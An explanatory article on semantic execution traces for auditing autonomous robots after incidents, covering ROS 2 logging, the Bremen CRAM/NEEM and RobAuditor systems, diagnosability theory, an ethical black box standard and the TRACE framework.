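# Semantic Execution Traces for Auditing Autonomous Agents After an Incident

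## What is a semantic execution trace?

A semantic execution trace is a time-ordered record of a run by a robot or other autonomous system. It links the system's sensor data and actions to readable statements of what the system believed and why it acted. After an incident, investigators use the trace for reconstruction, which means establishing what the system did, what it believed, and why it chose to act as it did. A system's belief state is whatever its software treats as true about its surroundings and task at a given moment, whether or not it is correct. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that the system has a mind.

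Interest in such records has grown as agents act for longer without supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Under this guidance, developers should log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, as well as its inputs and outputs.

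### Four records of one stop

Suppose a warehouse robot halts unexpectedly and a worker collides with it. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) uses this example to argue that investigators need better evidence than robots now provide. There could be four kinds of record of the same halt. The entries below are illustrative, except those in the last row, which come from Temel's simulated warehouse.

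| Record | What it contains for the stop | What an investigator must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor and motor data | Laser scans, camera images, wheel speeds, a velocity command of zero | What the software made of the scans, and why it braked |
| Ordinary software log | A timed line of text: "obstacle ahead, stopping" | Which obstacle, from which sensor, and what else the robot could have done |
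| Flight-recorder style log | Speed, heading and brake state over the last few seconds | The reason for braking |
| Semantic execution trace | Pedestrian at 1.5 m, collision risk 0.70, therefore stop | Whether the pedestrian was there, and whether the logged reason really produced the stop |

Raw data are the easiest to collect. Many robots run on ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, a software framework whose components exchange messages on named channels. Its recording tool saves these messages in a "bag", which ROS 2's *Rosbag2* page describes as "simply a file full of timestamped messages". A motion command in a bag is six numbers, three for linear speed and three for rotation. The beginner's example in ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data* records a simulated turtle moving about the screen for 48 seconds, which produces 3,013 messages, nine of them commands and the rest positions.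 A bag from the warehouse would let an investigator plot the robot's path and find the moment of braking, but it would not directly show why the robot braked. The opening post of *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 forum discussion among robot builders, observes that people almost always piece the reason together afterwards, by hand.

An ordinary software log is easier to read because it consists of sentences that programmers chose to print. According to ROS 2's *Logging and logger configuration*, each message has a severity level, such as DEBUG, INFO or WARN, and goes by default to the console, a file and the robot's network. But the messages are free text, so one programmer may write "obstacle ahead" where another writes "path blocked", and a message may not identify the scan that prompted it.

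A flight-recorder style log records less detail to ensure that the crucial seconds are preserved. It covers a fixed list of measurements, often only for the last stretch before some trigger. In the "snapshot mode" of ROS 2 bags, for example, the recorder keeps the most recent seconds in memory, overwrites the oldest data, and saves the buffer to disk only on request, such as after an error.

Temel's semantic record names the action, STOP, and gives a rationale: "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." It also states that the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2.0 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The record links the laser scan to a cluster of points, the cluster to the classification "pedestrian", and the classification to the distance and risk estimates that led to the stop. An investigator who doubts that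 there was a pedestrian can follow these links back to the scan and examine it. Temel tested the framework only in simulation, so the example shows what such a record looks like, but not how well it would work in a real warehouse.

The entry is symbolic, meaning that it consists of discrete, named items, such as "pedestrian" or "cup on table", that a person can read and a program can reason over. These names are of little use if one component writes "person" and another writes "pedestrian", so builders of semantic traces often take their terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things, actions and relations that gives each term a fixed meaning. If the ontology defines a pedestrian as a kind of person, a search for all stops caused by people will also find this one. The chain from the stop back to the scan is the entry's provenance, the recorded path from a statement or decision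 to the data and process that produced it.

### States and changes

What counts as a trace varies a good deal between branches of computer science. Ancona, Daoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Secret Life of Traces*, offer a definition wide enough for most of them. A trace has three parts:

⟨Run Event, [(State₀, Changer₀), (State₁, Changer₁), …, (Stateₙ, Changerₙ)], Final State⟩

The trace begins with a run event, which starts the system, for example when someone switches on a device or gives a planner a goal. A sequence of pairs follows, each consisting of the system's state and the "changer" that acted on that state. Ancona and colleagues avoid the word "action" because some changers, such as a step of deliberation, alter the system but not the world. The final state has no changer paired with it because no further change followed. The system determines which states can follow a given pair,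 and there may be several because the same change in the same state can have different outcomes.

A trace may omit either member of a pair. A trace with only changers is an event log, which is enough for a monitor to check whether a system has broken a rule. Explaining an event also requires states. For example, "going to restaurant" makes sense once the record includes the internal state "feeling hungry" and the external state "empty fridge". In these terms, a semantic execution trace includes the states and expresses them in readable form.

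Ancona and colleagues give an extract from a real log of this kind. A simulated cleaning robot, r1, looks for garbage on a grid and carries it to a second robot, r2, for burning. At the start of the third reasoning cycle, r1 believes that it is at (0,0) and r2 is at (1,1), and both beliefs are tagged as coming from perception. New perceptions then place r1 at (1,0) and show garbage there. An investigator can therefore see from the log that r1's belief about its own position was one step out of date when the cycle began. The extract also lists two plans for the same goal, one for when r1 believes there is no garbage where it stands and one for when it believes there is. Anyone who knows what r1 believed at that moment can tell which plan was open to it and why.

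The definition also covers systems with no such beliefs to print. One of the examples is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts. The user's prompt is the run event, and each piece of text the model feeds back to itself is a changer. The state consists of the model's neurons and parameters, which Ancona and colleagues describe as "not inspectable", so someone reading a record of this process can understand the changes but not the states.

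### A gauge read twice

A small example makes clear why the sequence of beliefs matters and not only the last one. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, study systems that merge reports from robots and fixed sensors into one shared belief about a site. In an appendix they replay a recorded log in which a robot inspects a gauge:

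| Step | Robot's report | Confidence | Contradiction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gauge normal | 0.82 | None | Monitor |
| 2 | Gauge abnormal | 0.77 | Severity 0.631 | Verify |

After the second report, the system's combined belief is 0.516 for "normal" and 0.484 for "abnormal". Bezerra and Yamazaki call their method confidence-sum fusion. It appears to divide each confidence by the sum of the two, since 0.82 / 1.59 = 0.516 and 0.77 / 1.59 = 0.484.

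Suppose the gauge belonged to a boiler that later failed, and only the final belief survived. An investigator would conclude that the system had no idea whether the gauge was normal. That was true at the last moment, but it is misleading about how the system got there. Under this rule, two hesitant reports, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.385, would produce the same near-tie as two confident reports that contradict each other, but hesitation caused by a blurred camera calls for a different repair. The sum also discards the order of the reports. "Normal, then abnormal" could mean that the gauge changed between two correct readings, and the reverse order would suggest a different history.

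With the whole trace, the investigator can also judge each decision by the evidence available when the system made it. "Monitor" was a reasonable choice when the only report was "normal", though it would look careless if judged against the final near-tie. Both reports came from the same robot, so they are not independent evidence. The record of the contradiction includes the robot's position and the path to the camera image for each report, so someone can look at the gauge as the robot saw it.

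The log contains two observations. Bezerra and Yamazaki present it as a demonstration that their software can process recorded data, not as an evaluation of a robot. Their main experiment, on 350 synthetic scenarios, supports the point more strongly. They asked small open language models to update a belief after each report. With three of the four main ways of formatting the evidence, one model's beliefs were correct in only 20 to 25 per cent of cases after the third report, which is where most scenarios introduce the awkward evidence. After the fourth report, they were correct in 62 to 81 per cent. Testing only the final answer would have missed the drop in accuracy after the third report.

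### Accident recorders and self-describing robots

The older of the idea's two origins is the accident recorder. Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*, recounts that American regulators issued recorder rules twice in the 1940s and withdrew them both times because no suitable device existed. A third rule, in 1957, required larger high-flying airliners to carry a crash-protected recorder by 1 July 1958. The recorder scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time onto a metal foil. The foil advanced about six inches an hour, so an entire accident could occupy a tenth of an inch. Airliners built after August 2002 had to record 88 parameters. Cockpit voice recorders, compulsory on many airliners from 1966 and 1967, were perhaps the closest that aviation came to a record of belief, since investigators could hear what the crew thought was happening. For cars,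 a 2006 US rule set the minimum data for any crash recorder a manufacturer chose to fit, and the European Union has required recorders in new models since July 2022. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes an equivalent for robots that would log internal status as well as sensor data.

The second line began in robotics, with machines that worked from explicit goals and plans and could therefore log their own reasoning. *Becoming Action-aware through Reasoning about Logged Plan Execution Traces* (Mösenlechner, Demmel and Beetz, 2010) describes a robot system that used logs of its plans to explain its control decisions, diagnose the causes of its failures and answer queries about its beliefs. Later tools stored different types of data separately. KnowRob's *Reasoning about logged robot experiences* explains that plan events went into a file as instances of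 ontology terms, while bulky data such as positions and perception results went into a database. Beetz also co-authored *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tracing framework developed in Bremen that logs sensor data together with annotated belief states.

### When does a readable belief explain a decision?

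Anyone who relies on such a trace after an accident needs to know whether the logged beliefs explain the agent's choices. The cleaning robot's do, because its software checks those beliefs when it selects a plan. Its programmers wrote plans whose conditions refer to the beliefs, so a different belief about garbage would make a different plan apply.

Many current robots are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, usually in a neural network, instead of from written rules. A learned system can still contain a readable belief. For example, a network may only label an object "pedestrian" and pass the label to a written rule that applies the brakes, so the log can record the label that the rule used. An end-to-end policy is harder to audit, because a single network maps sensor input to actions and need not produce a readable step in between. In Temel's account of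 the warehouse accident, a network passes sensor data through millions of parameters and produces a stop command, leaving no chain of evidence for the investigator to follow.

Engineers could add a component to such a robot that writes "pedestrian ahead" beside every stop command. The resulting log might look exactly like a semantic trace, but it would explain the robot's stops only if the network would have acted differently without the pedestrian. Engineers could not determine that from the log alone.

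In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, one builder considered it hard, if not impossible, to understand why a neural network made a given decision, and the developer who had opened the discussion largely agreed. That developer proposed letting the model only advise, leaving the decision to fixed rules, and logging every case in which the decision differed from the model's suggestion. An investigator could then explain why the rules accepted or rejected a suggestion, but not why the model made it.

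## How does a robot record what it believed while it acted?

Michael Beetz's research group, formerly in Munich and now at the University of Bremen, has worked on this problem since at least 2010 and has the most fully developed system. Its robots set tables, fetch milk from the fridge and, more recently, handle the kits laboratories use to test medicines for microbes. Before any logging starts, programmers write the robot's plans so that its goals and beliefs are stored in the program's memory as named items. The logger then copies each item, with the time, whenever it changes.

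### Copying beliefs out of a running plan

The group's control system is CRAM, the Cognitive Robot Abstract Machine. Mösenlechner and colleagues added logging to it based on the observation that anything a program uses to choose its next step must at some point be on its execution stack, the part of memory that holds the running routines and their variables. A full history of the stack therefore includes all the beliefs that the robot's plans used.

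CRAM keeps this history in two structures. One is a task tree, which records every routine the robot started, when it began and ended, and whether it succeeded. Programmers label the important routines with their purpose. For example, a routine for putting a mug on the table has the label Achieve(Loc(Mug, Table)), and one of the routines beneath it in the tree is Achieve(ObjectInHand(Mug)). The second routine's position under the first shows that the robot picked up the mug in order to put it on the table.

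The other structure records "fluents", variables that track a changing feature of the world, such as the robot's estimated position. Each new value is logged with a timestamp. A fluent can also be computed from other fluents. For example, "cup-gripped?" becomes true when the hand is close enough to the cup's handle, at roughly the right angle, and both fingers press hard enough. If the cup is later found broken on the floor, an investigator can look up when "cup-gripped?" became true and which measurements made it true.

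This log records intentions and beliefs separately. The label Achieve(ObjectInHand(Mug)) shows only that the robot was trying to pick up the mug. The belief that the mug is in its hand comes from a pick-up event, which CRAM logs when the arm's software reports success. If that report is wrong, for instance because the mug slipped at the last moment, the log will contain a false belief. An investigator needs to see that false belief because the robot based its next steps on it.

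Mösenlechner and colleagues noticed no slowdown from the logging. Their version kept the log in memory and wrote it all to disk only after the plan had finished. This is good enough for debugging, but a collision that cut the robot's power would erase the log.

The log also did not record the inner workings of the separate programs that handled vision, driving and grasping, which "appear as black boxes to the plan". The plan sent such a program a description, say of a white mug on the table, and got back a status and a result. The log could therefore show that the robot believed a mug was on the table, but not how the vision software had found it. Much of the group's later work fills this gap.

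### Adding the experience to the story

The group's later format is the narrative-enabled episodic memory, or NEEM, which links sensor data to events as the plan represents them. According to *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023), a NEEM consists of an "experience", a detailed low-level recording of an activity, and a "narrative" that explains what is happening in it.

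Alt and colleagues describe the same format as three layers. The lowest holds raw data, such as colour and depth images, joint positions and force readings. Above it, a layer of symbolic states gives the positions of objects, the robot's posture and the state of each task. The top layer contains semantic annotations of events, goals and outcomes. If a robot closed its gripper on a canister, the raw layer would contain the changing positions of its fingers, and the symbolic layer would contain the canister's position and a grasping task in progress. The annotations would record that the grasp was part of putting the canister into a tray, and whether it worked.

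The terms in the upper layers come from an ontology called the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA), which covers the physical side of an activity and its meaning. In SOMA, an action carries out a task, and the things involved in the action have roles. In a grasp, the robot arm is the agent and the canister is the "patient", the thing acted on. Hawkin, Jongebloed and colleagues point out in *neem lab* that a shared ontology makes recordings comparable even across different tools or conditions.

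NEEMs were designed to help robots learn, not to help people investigate accidents. Hawkin and colleagues describe a database that lets robots learn from their own past runs and from human demonstrations. It keeps failures as well as successes because a robot can learn what to avoid from both. *From Interaction to Demonstration Quality in Virtual Reality* (2026) used the format to record volunteers doing everyday tasks in a virtual copy of a real Bremen kitchen. Because the format stores the pose of every object over time, the researchers could play a task back and assess how well the person had done it.

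According to the 2023 CRAM paper, the last instant of the NEEM a robot is still recording as it works is its current belief state. The paper mentions this only briefly, but it is the most useful property for an auditor. The robot can consult the record to diagnose a failure and recover from it, so the log affects what the robot does, unlike a "pedestrian ahead" note added beside a network's stop commands.

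Engineers can inspect part of the robot's belief state visually. CRAM maintains a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings built with computer game technology, in which every relevant object also has a symbolic name. An engineer can render the simulated scene from a given moment and compare it with the real camera image. If a glass appears only in the camera image, it was missing from the robot's belief state. CRAM makes what its developers call a weak closed-world assumption, which means the robot reasons as if it knew about every object around it while it keeps watching for new ones. It would therefore plan as if any object missing from its belief state, such as a person's hand, were not there.

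### A robot in the sterility laboratory

The framework that Alt and colleagues published in 2025 grew out of TraceBot, a European project to let robots carry out sterility tests. Manufacturers must check medical products for microbes, and people still do this by hand, which risks contaminating the samples. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, on the European Commission's CORDIS site, names traceability and verification as the main technical barriers to using robots for these tests. A laboratory has to show that each step was done as prescribed, and medical regulation requires an audit trail.

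One step of the test is to pick up a transparent canister and insert it into a tight hole in a drain tray. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which someone unexpectedly moved the canister and the robot failed to grasp it. Three pieces of software connect the camera to the audit trail.

The robot first has to find the canister, using a vision framework named RoboKudo. *An Open and Flexible Robot Perception Framework for Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Mania, Stelter and colleagues, 2024) explains that RoboKudo arranges vision methods in a tree. Some branches run their methods one after another, some run them in parallel, and a "fallback" branch tries an alternative when the preferred method fails. For an ordinary object on a table, a typical sequence turns the depth image into a cloud of points, finds the flat surface, groups the points above it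 into objects and estimates each object's colour and pose. A depth camera can barely detect a transparent canister, so the robot needs a different method to find it. All the methods write their findings into a shared structure that also holds the sensor data, and each finding refers to the region of the data it describes.

With this arrangement, Alt and colleagues record details that CRAM's log left out in 2010: which vision methods ran, in what order and with what intermediate results, how confident each method was, and why the software chose it. For the canister, a trace could show that RoboKudo ran a depth-based method first, then switched to another because the first method's confidence was low. If the robot reached for the wrong place, an investigator could see which method had supplied the position.

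The digital twin then predicts the result of the action. It copies the real arm's movement as it happens, using the joint positions that the robot reports, and works out what the scene should look like if the action succeeds. *Towards Autonomous Verification* (Mania, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tries to put a small red cap on a canister but fails to grip the cap, and does not notice because its touch sensors are noisy. The simulation shows the cap on the canister, but the camera shows a canister with no cap, and the mismatch reveals the failure. The same comparison could expose a failed grasp of the canister itself, which would be in the gripper in the rendered image and somewhere else in the photograph. The trace stores the prediction with the observation, so an investigator can see what result the robot expected.

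A small cap changes so few pixels that a comparison of whole images can easily miss it. The developers used SOMA's notion of parts to direct the comparison to the spot where the cap should be. They tested this on 1,713 images of three actions: attaching a red cap, attaching a yellow cap and removing a blue needle cap. Comparing only the relevant part worked better than comparing the whole object. The best method compared RoboKudo's descriptions of the two images. It outperformed a simple comparison of colours and neural networks that scored visual similarity.

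RoboKudo's own detections keep the twin up to date, so any object it misses will also be missing from the simulated scene. RoboKudo also describes both images, so it may make the same mistake twice. The experiment was not designed to measure this weakness in the comparison. Agreement between the two images is good evidence about a cap that the software was told to look for, but weaker evidence about objects it was not told to look for.

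### From grasp to audit entry

The last component is RobAuditor, which stores a record of the action, checks whether the action worked and writes the audit trail. It runs alongside the robot's control program, and the two communicate through a formal query language. When the grasp begins, the control program sends a statement that creates a new episode containing an action of type "Grasping", the object "Canister", the agent "LeftUR10Arm" and a start time. RobAuditor represents this information in SOMTA, an extension of SOMA for traceable activities, and stores it in a NEEM with the sensor data.

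At any later time, even after the robot has finished, the control program or a person can ask whether the grasp succeeded. RobAuditor looks up the kind of action, the objects involved and the sensors that were available, then selects suitable "verifiers", which are small programs that each check one kind of action. One published example checks grasps using camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its specification lists the objects it can handle, such as canisters and cylindrical bottles, and the gripper it is designed for. Other verifiers use touch, sound, simulation or logical rules. A verifier can also query RobAuditor for facts it needs, such as the diameter of the canister.

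Each verifier returns a verdict with four parts:

| Part | Form | What it might contain after the failed grasp (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | True or false | False |
| Confidence | A number up to 1 | 0.9 |
| Explanation | Text | The fingers closed further than the canister's diameter allows |
| Recovery plan | Actions with a strategy code | Look for the canister again, then repeat the grasp |

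The strategy codes cover five responses to failure: repeating the action, going back several steps, calling a person, bringing in a new object, and adding a new action. Going back several steps is suitable when a canister has moved, because repeating the grasp at the old position would fail again.

RobAuditor merges the verdicts, stores the result in the NEEM and, on request, produces the audit trail as a PDF for people and a structured file for machines. The trail summarises what the robot did and when, who or what took part, how it went and why. It can include pictures from the NEEM, since a photograph of an empty gripper may convince an inspector faster than a written description. In the demonstration, the trail showed the failed grasp, RobAuditor generated a recovery plan, and the robot followed it to complete the insertion.

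The resulting NEEM also contains things the robot did not believe at the time. RobAuditor refines the incoming trace by re-enacting it in the digital twin. In an example from Kenghagho and colleagues, a robot inserts a needle into a bottle cap. At the symbolic level the needle is in the cap, but the simulated forces show that it would have broken. KnowRob, the group's reasoning software, also computes many logical statements only when someone asks for them. If an investigator asks whether the canister was upright, KnowRob may work out the answer from the logged pose, even though the robot never considered the question. Such answers help establish what happened, but to judge why the robot acted, an investigator has to separate them from the values its plan had read beforehand.

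### Seven successes that add up to a failure

An insertion consists of smaller actions, and RobAuditor has to merge their verdicts into one. The algorithm published by Kenghagho and colleagues starts with 1 and multiplies it by a factor for each result. The factor is *c* for a "success" with confidence *c*, and 1 − *c* for a "failure" with confidence *c*. The product *p* is meant to be the probability that everything succeeded. If *p* is above 0.5, the merged verdict is "success" with confidence *p*; otherwise it is "failure" with confidence 1 − *p*. The algorithm then joins the explanations of the results that agree with the merged verdict, and assembles the recovery plan in the same way.

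The paper works no numerical example, but the rule is easy to try out. The following figures are a calculation from the published algorithm, not results from a robot:

| Results to merge | Product | Merged verdict | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes at 0.9 | 0.531 | Success, confidence 0.531 | All six results |
| Seven successes at 0.9 | 0.478 | Failure, confidence 0.522 | Nowhere |
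| Six successes at 0.9 and one failure at 0.8 | 0.106 | Failure, confidence 0.894 | The one failed result |

The bottom row shows the case the rule was made for, in which one part failed, so the whole counts as failed and the explanation identifies that part. The rule is also cautious, as one would want in a medical laboratory. A single "failure" with a confidence of at least 0.5 always makes the merged verdict a failure, however many successes it is merged with.

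The rule gives the wrong result when there are seven successes: every part of the action reports success with high confidence, yet RobAuditor reports that the action as a whole failed. Since no part reported a failure, there is no explanation or recovery plan to attach, and an inspector would learn that the insertion had failed but not how. The algorithm then combines this verdict with a separate check on whether the action was feasible, using a rule defined in the software's code rather than in the paper.

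Multiplying seven confidences of 0.9 gives 0.478. If the steps were independent, this would be the chance that all seven worked, so it would be slightly more likely than not that at least one had failed. But the steps of an insertion are not independent. If the canister is sitting in the tray at the end, the grasp almost certainly worked, and multiplying the two confidences ignores this. The cut-off at 0.5 then turns a mild doubt about the whole task into a verdict of failure. Longer tasks require higher confidence from each verifier to avoid this. At 0.95 per part, the merged verdict becomes a failure at the fourteenth success, and at 0.99 at the sixty-ninth.

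RobAuditor stores a verdict for each smaller action in the NEEM, so an investigator who knows the rule can check those verdicts and see that every action was recorded as successful. Someone who had only the merged verdict could spend a long time looking for a fault that never occurred.

Kenghagho and colleagues acknowledge that the confidences also rest on the judgement of whoever designed the ontology and the verifiers, and that this could raise ethical problems. To address this, they estimated from past runs how often each action succeeds with each object. The data were sparse, so they assumed that failures follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period, and fitted only its average. The estimates mostly matched their experience. For example, gripping a tube was reliable, while seeing or simulating one was hard. They had too few experiments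 on inserting a bottle, so the model treated that action as "infinitely hard" by default.

### What has been demonstrated

Kenghagho and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They connected RobAuditor to two pairs of industrial arms with different grippers and to a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. They also used two control systems, CRAM and a framework of reusable skills. This variety supports their claim that RobAuditor can be plugged into different robots. The canister demonstration also shows that a real gripper's failure can be recorded in a readable trail and followed by a successful second attempt.

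Neither result shows that the trail helps people find out what went wrong. In the demonstration, the experimenters already knew that someone had moved the canister. To test this, researchers could give trails from failed runs to people who did not know the cause, give raw logs to a comparable group, and count how many in each group found the cause. Neither Kenghagho and colleagues nor Alt and colleagues report such a study. The test on 1,713 images measured only whether software could tell a successful action from a failed one. Alt and colleagues only "hypothesize" that readable logs of perception may increase trust.

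Public descriptions of the project make stronger claims. *Automating pharmaceutical laboratory environments*, the Commission's CORDIS article on the results, states that every step can be "logged, reconstructed and verified". In it, the project's coordinator, Maike Neumann, says that the system understands and explains the reasoning behind its tasks. The logging is well documented, but the published evidence for the reconstruction is a design and a demonstration.

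### Is the black box gone?

Alt and colleagues also claim that completely documenting the robot's reasoning means "eliminating the black-box problem". This is true of the part of the system that consists of plans, rules and named beliefs, and of the simulated cleaning robot's log.

It is harder to maintain for the vision software, RoboKudo, a framework for combining methods, some of which are neural networks. Its developers tested it in a household experiment where a robot had to recognise which object a person was pointing at, carry it behind the person and put it down where the person pointed next. One network, YOLOv8, located the person's joints. Another, CLIP, which matches images to phrases, classified the person as "standing" or "pointing". An ordinary geometric routine then calculated the direction of the arm.

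The robot completed 22 of 31 runs. It failed four times mainly because an object slipped, three times because it lost track of the person, and twice because it misjudged where the person was pointing. A full trace of one of those last two runs would show the joint positions, the label "pointing" and the calculated direction, in that order. If the joint positions were right and the direction was wrong, the fault must be in the geometric routine, and a programmer could find the faulty line. If YOLOv8 had put the elbow in the wrong place, an investigator would know which component had failed and what its output was, but could not tell from the trace why the network made that error. The framework therefore helps investigators by replacing one large black box with several small ones whose inputs and outputs are recorded, but it does not remove the black-box problem entirely.

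RobAuditor's explanations need similar care. A verifier may use any method, including a neural network trained to detect failures, and its explanation is just text returned with the decision. The interface does not check that this text describes how the verifier reached its decision, so an audit trail could contain explanations as unsupported as the added "pedestrian ahead" note. Anyone can write a verifier, and Kenghagho and colleagues, who recognize part of this danger, name the regulation of verifiers as a major concern for future work.

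## What must a record contain for a decision to be reconstructed?

The Bremen group designed its logs mainly so that robots could learn from them. An investigator needs a way to tell, ideally before any accident, whether a given log could settle a dispute about what a robot did and why. Since 1995, control engineers have had a test for whether a log can show what a robot did, but showing why it did so requires a stricter test.

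### Two runs that leave the same log

Suppose a warehouse robot logs only its commands. It stops on Monday because it detects a pedestrian, and on Tuesday because its battery is low.

| Run | What happens | Log just after the stop | Log a few minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Robot detects a pedestrian, stops, pedestrian leaves, robot drives on | STOP | STOP, GO |
| Tuesday | Battery runs low, robot stops, worker changes the battery, robot reboots | STOP | STOP, BOOT |

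Just after the stop, nobody could tell from Monday's log that the robot had detected a pedestrian, because Tuesday's run produced the same log without a pedestrian.

Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995) turned this idea into a formal property in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. They treat a run as a sequence of events, of which the log captures only some. Write P(w) for the log that a run w leaves behind. A log ℓ then establishes an event f if

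every possible run w with P(w) = ℓ contains f.

The log does not establish f if even one run without f could leave the same log. The system is "diagnosable" for f if there is some number n such that, once f has happened and at least n more events have followed, the log always establishes f. If Monday's and Tuesday's runs are the only possible ones, the warehouse robot is diagnosable with n = 3. Three events after the detection (the stop, the pedestrian leaving, and the restart), the log contains STOP and GO, which only Monday's run can produce.

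The definition allows this delay because Sampath and colleagues assumed that the system keeps running, which an accident investigator cannot assume. If the collision cuts the robot's power, the GO that would have distinguished Monday from Tuesday never reaches the log. A log meant for accidents should therefore contain enough to identify the important events by the time the robot acts on them.

Considering "every possible run" requires someone to list what the system can do, and an incomplete list gives false certainty. If the engineers forgot that a low battery also stops the robot, the entry STOP would seem to prove that there was a pedestrian.

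When a good list exists, engineers can apply the test to a design before they build it. Sampath and colleagues construct a "diagnoser", a program that reads the logged events one at a time and tracks every state and fault that could have produced them. If the diagnoser can stay undecided forever after a fault, the log is missing something. Here, the gap is easy to fix by logging the battery level at each stop.

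### From what happened to why

A log that shows a robot detected a pedestrian and stopped does not establish that it stopped because of the pedestrian. For example, a robot might have one written rule that makes it stop either when a pedestrian is closer than 2.0 metres and the collision risk is at least 0.2, or when the battery is below 10 per cent. The distance and risk thresholds come from Temel's simulated warehouse, while the battery condition and the runs below are made up for illustration.

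| Run | Distance | Risk | Battery | Command | What would have prevented the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 m | 0.70 | 60% | STOP | More distance, or less risk |
| B | 6.0 m | 0.05 | 8% | STOP | A charged battery |
| C | 1.5 m | 0.70 | 8% | STOP | No single change |

A log that records the distance and the risk but not the battery level can distinguish run A from run B, but not from run C. For run C, such a log would be accurate but misleading. If a company responded to run C by retuning its pedestrian detector, the robot would still stop.

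The log must include the variables on which the disputed decision depended. The usual way to find them is to change one variable, keep the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. This method fails in Run C, where either condition was enough to stop the robot, so changing only one makes no difference. The log must therefore include every condition that was sufficient for the action, not only the first one the software checked.

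The thresholds are variables too. Suppose an update after the accident lowers the stopping distance from 2.0 to 1.2 metres. An investigator who applied the new rule to run A's log would conclude that the robot should have kept going, and might look for a fault in the brakes. The log must therefore include the software version and its settings, or some way to recover them. With a written rule, a programmer can at least read the rule to see which variables to record.

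### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the equivalent of a flight recorder in social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. Researchers have since tried it out in staged accidents. Winfield and colleagues call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one.

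The box holds three types of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. One "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which contain what the robot sensed and did. When the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

The decC field matters most for reconstruction. It contains a four-digit code for the robot's next action, such as turning left, followed by a text string for the reason. The field is optional, and a manufacturer that includes it may leave the reason empty. Apart from its label, size and date stamps, a robot data record has only two compulsory fields, the robot's own clock time and a checksum, so a robot could comply with the draft without logging any sensor readings.

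The draft includes an example record from a small wheeled robot with infrared sensors. Its decision field contains "0020:obstacle detected". According to a comment printed beside the example, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but that comment is not part of the record. The draft leaves the numbering of codes to the manufacturer, so an investigator would have to look up 0020 in the manufacturer's list. Most of the sensor values are 0.05, but sensor 6 has 0.23 and sensor 7 has 0.15, so the obstacle was presumably near those two. The record does not include the software's threshold for detecting an obstacle, so nobody could check from the log alone whether 0.23 should have triggered a turn.

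Another weakness is the suggested default timing of one record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one camera image every ten seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, so a pedestrian could enter the robot's path and be hit without appearing in any record. The draft's example box contains 400 records, which would cover 13 minutes and 20 seconds at the default two-second rate.

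Winfield and colleagues want the box to be passive, with data flowing only from the robot to the box, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. They note that a robot that consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule. Passivity also creates a problem for the auditor, because the reason string, unlike the beliefs in CRAM's log, need not have played any part in the robot's choice. It could therefore be as unsupported as the "pedestrian ahead" note.

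### TRACE

Temel starts from the decision instead of the sensors. His framework, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), divides the robot's software into four layers, each of which writes to the log.

The perception layer outputs entities, which are detected things such as a pedestrian or a forklift. Each entity has an identifier, a class, a position, a confidence for every possible class, and an evidence set. The evidence set names the sensors that contributed, how much weight each had, and which region of the sensor data supported the detection. The belief layer arranges the entities in a graph and adds states that no sensor measures directly, such as "aisle blocked". Each inferred state has links back to the entities it came from, with a probability on each link. The action layer then chooses a command and logs it as

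a* = ⟨command, alternatives, rationale, counterfactual conditions⟩

where the counterfactual conditions are the changes that would have led to a different command. Finally, the verification layer compares the intended movement with the actual one. The full record for each cycle is

T = ⟨time, entities, belief graph, a*, deviation, flags⟩.

Set side by side, the two designs answer different questions:

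| What an investigator wants to know | Ethical black box | TRACE, with the pedestrian stop as the example |
|---|---|---|
| When was this? | Date and time to the millisecond, plus the robot's own clock | A timestamp for each cycle, ten per second |
| What did the sensors measure? | Optional fields, including camera images and sound | A reference to the laser scan and the region that mattered |
| What did the robot take to be there? | No field | A pedestrian at 1.5 m, linked to a cluster of laser points |
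| What did it decide? | Optional code | STOP |
| Why? | Optional text | "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70" |
| What else could it have done? | No field | Slow down or continue |
| What would have changed its mind? | No field | A distance of at least 2.0 m, or a risk below 0.2 |
| Did the motors obey? | Optional demanded and actual values | Deviation between intended and actual behaviour |
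| Which software version was running? | Optional robot version number | No field in the published format |
| Who is responsible for the robot? | Name and contact details, required | No field in the published format |

TRACE comes much closer than the black box to passing the causal test, because its record for the stop contains both variables in the pedestrian rule and the thresholds at which the decision would have changed. The black box is better at recording identity and clock time, which are also necessary. The black box also has a spare field that manufacturers may define, so a company could store TRACE's beliefs there.

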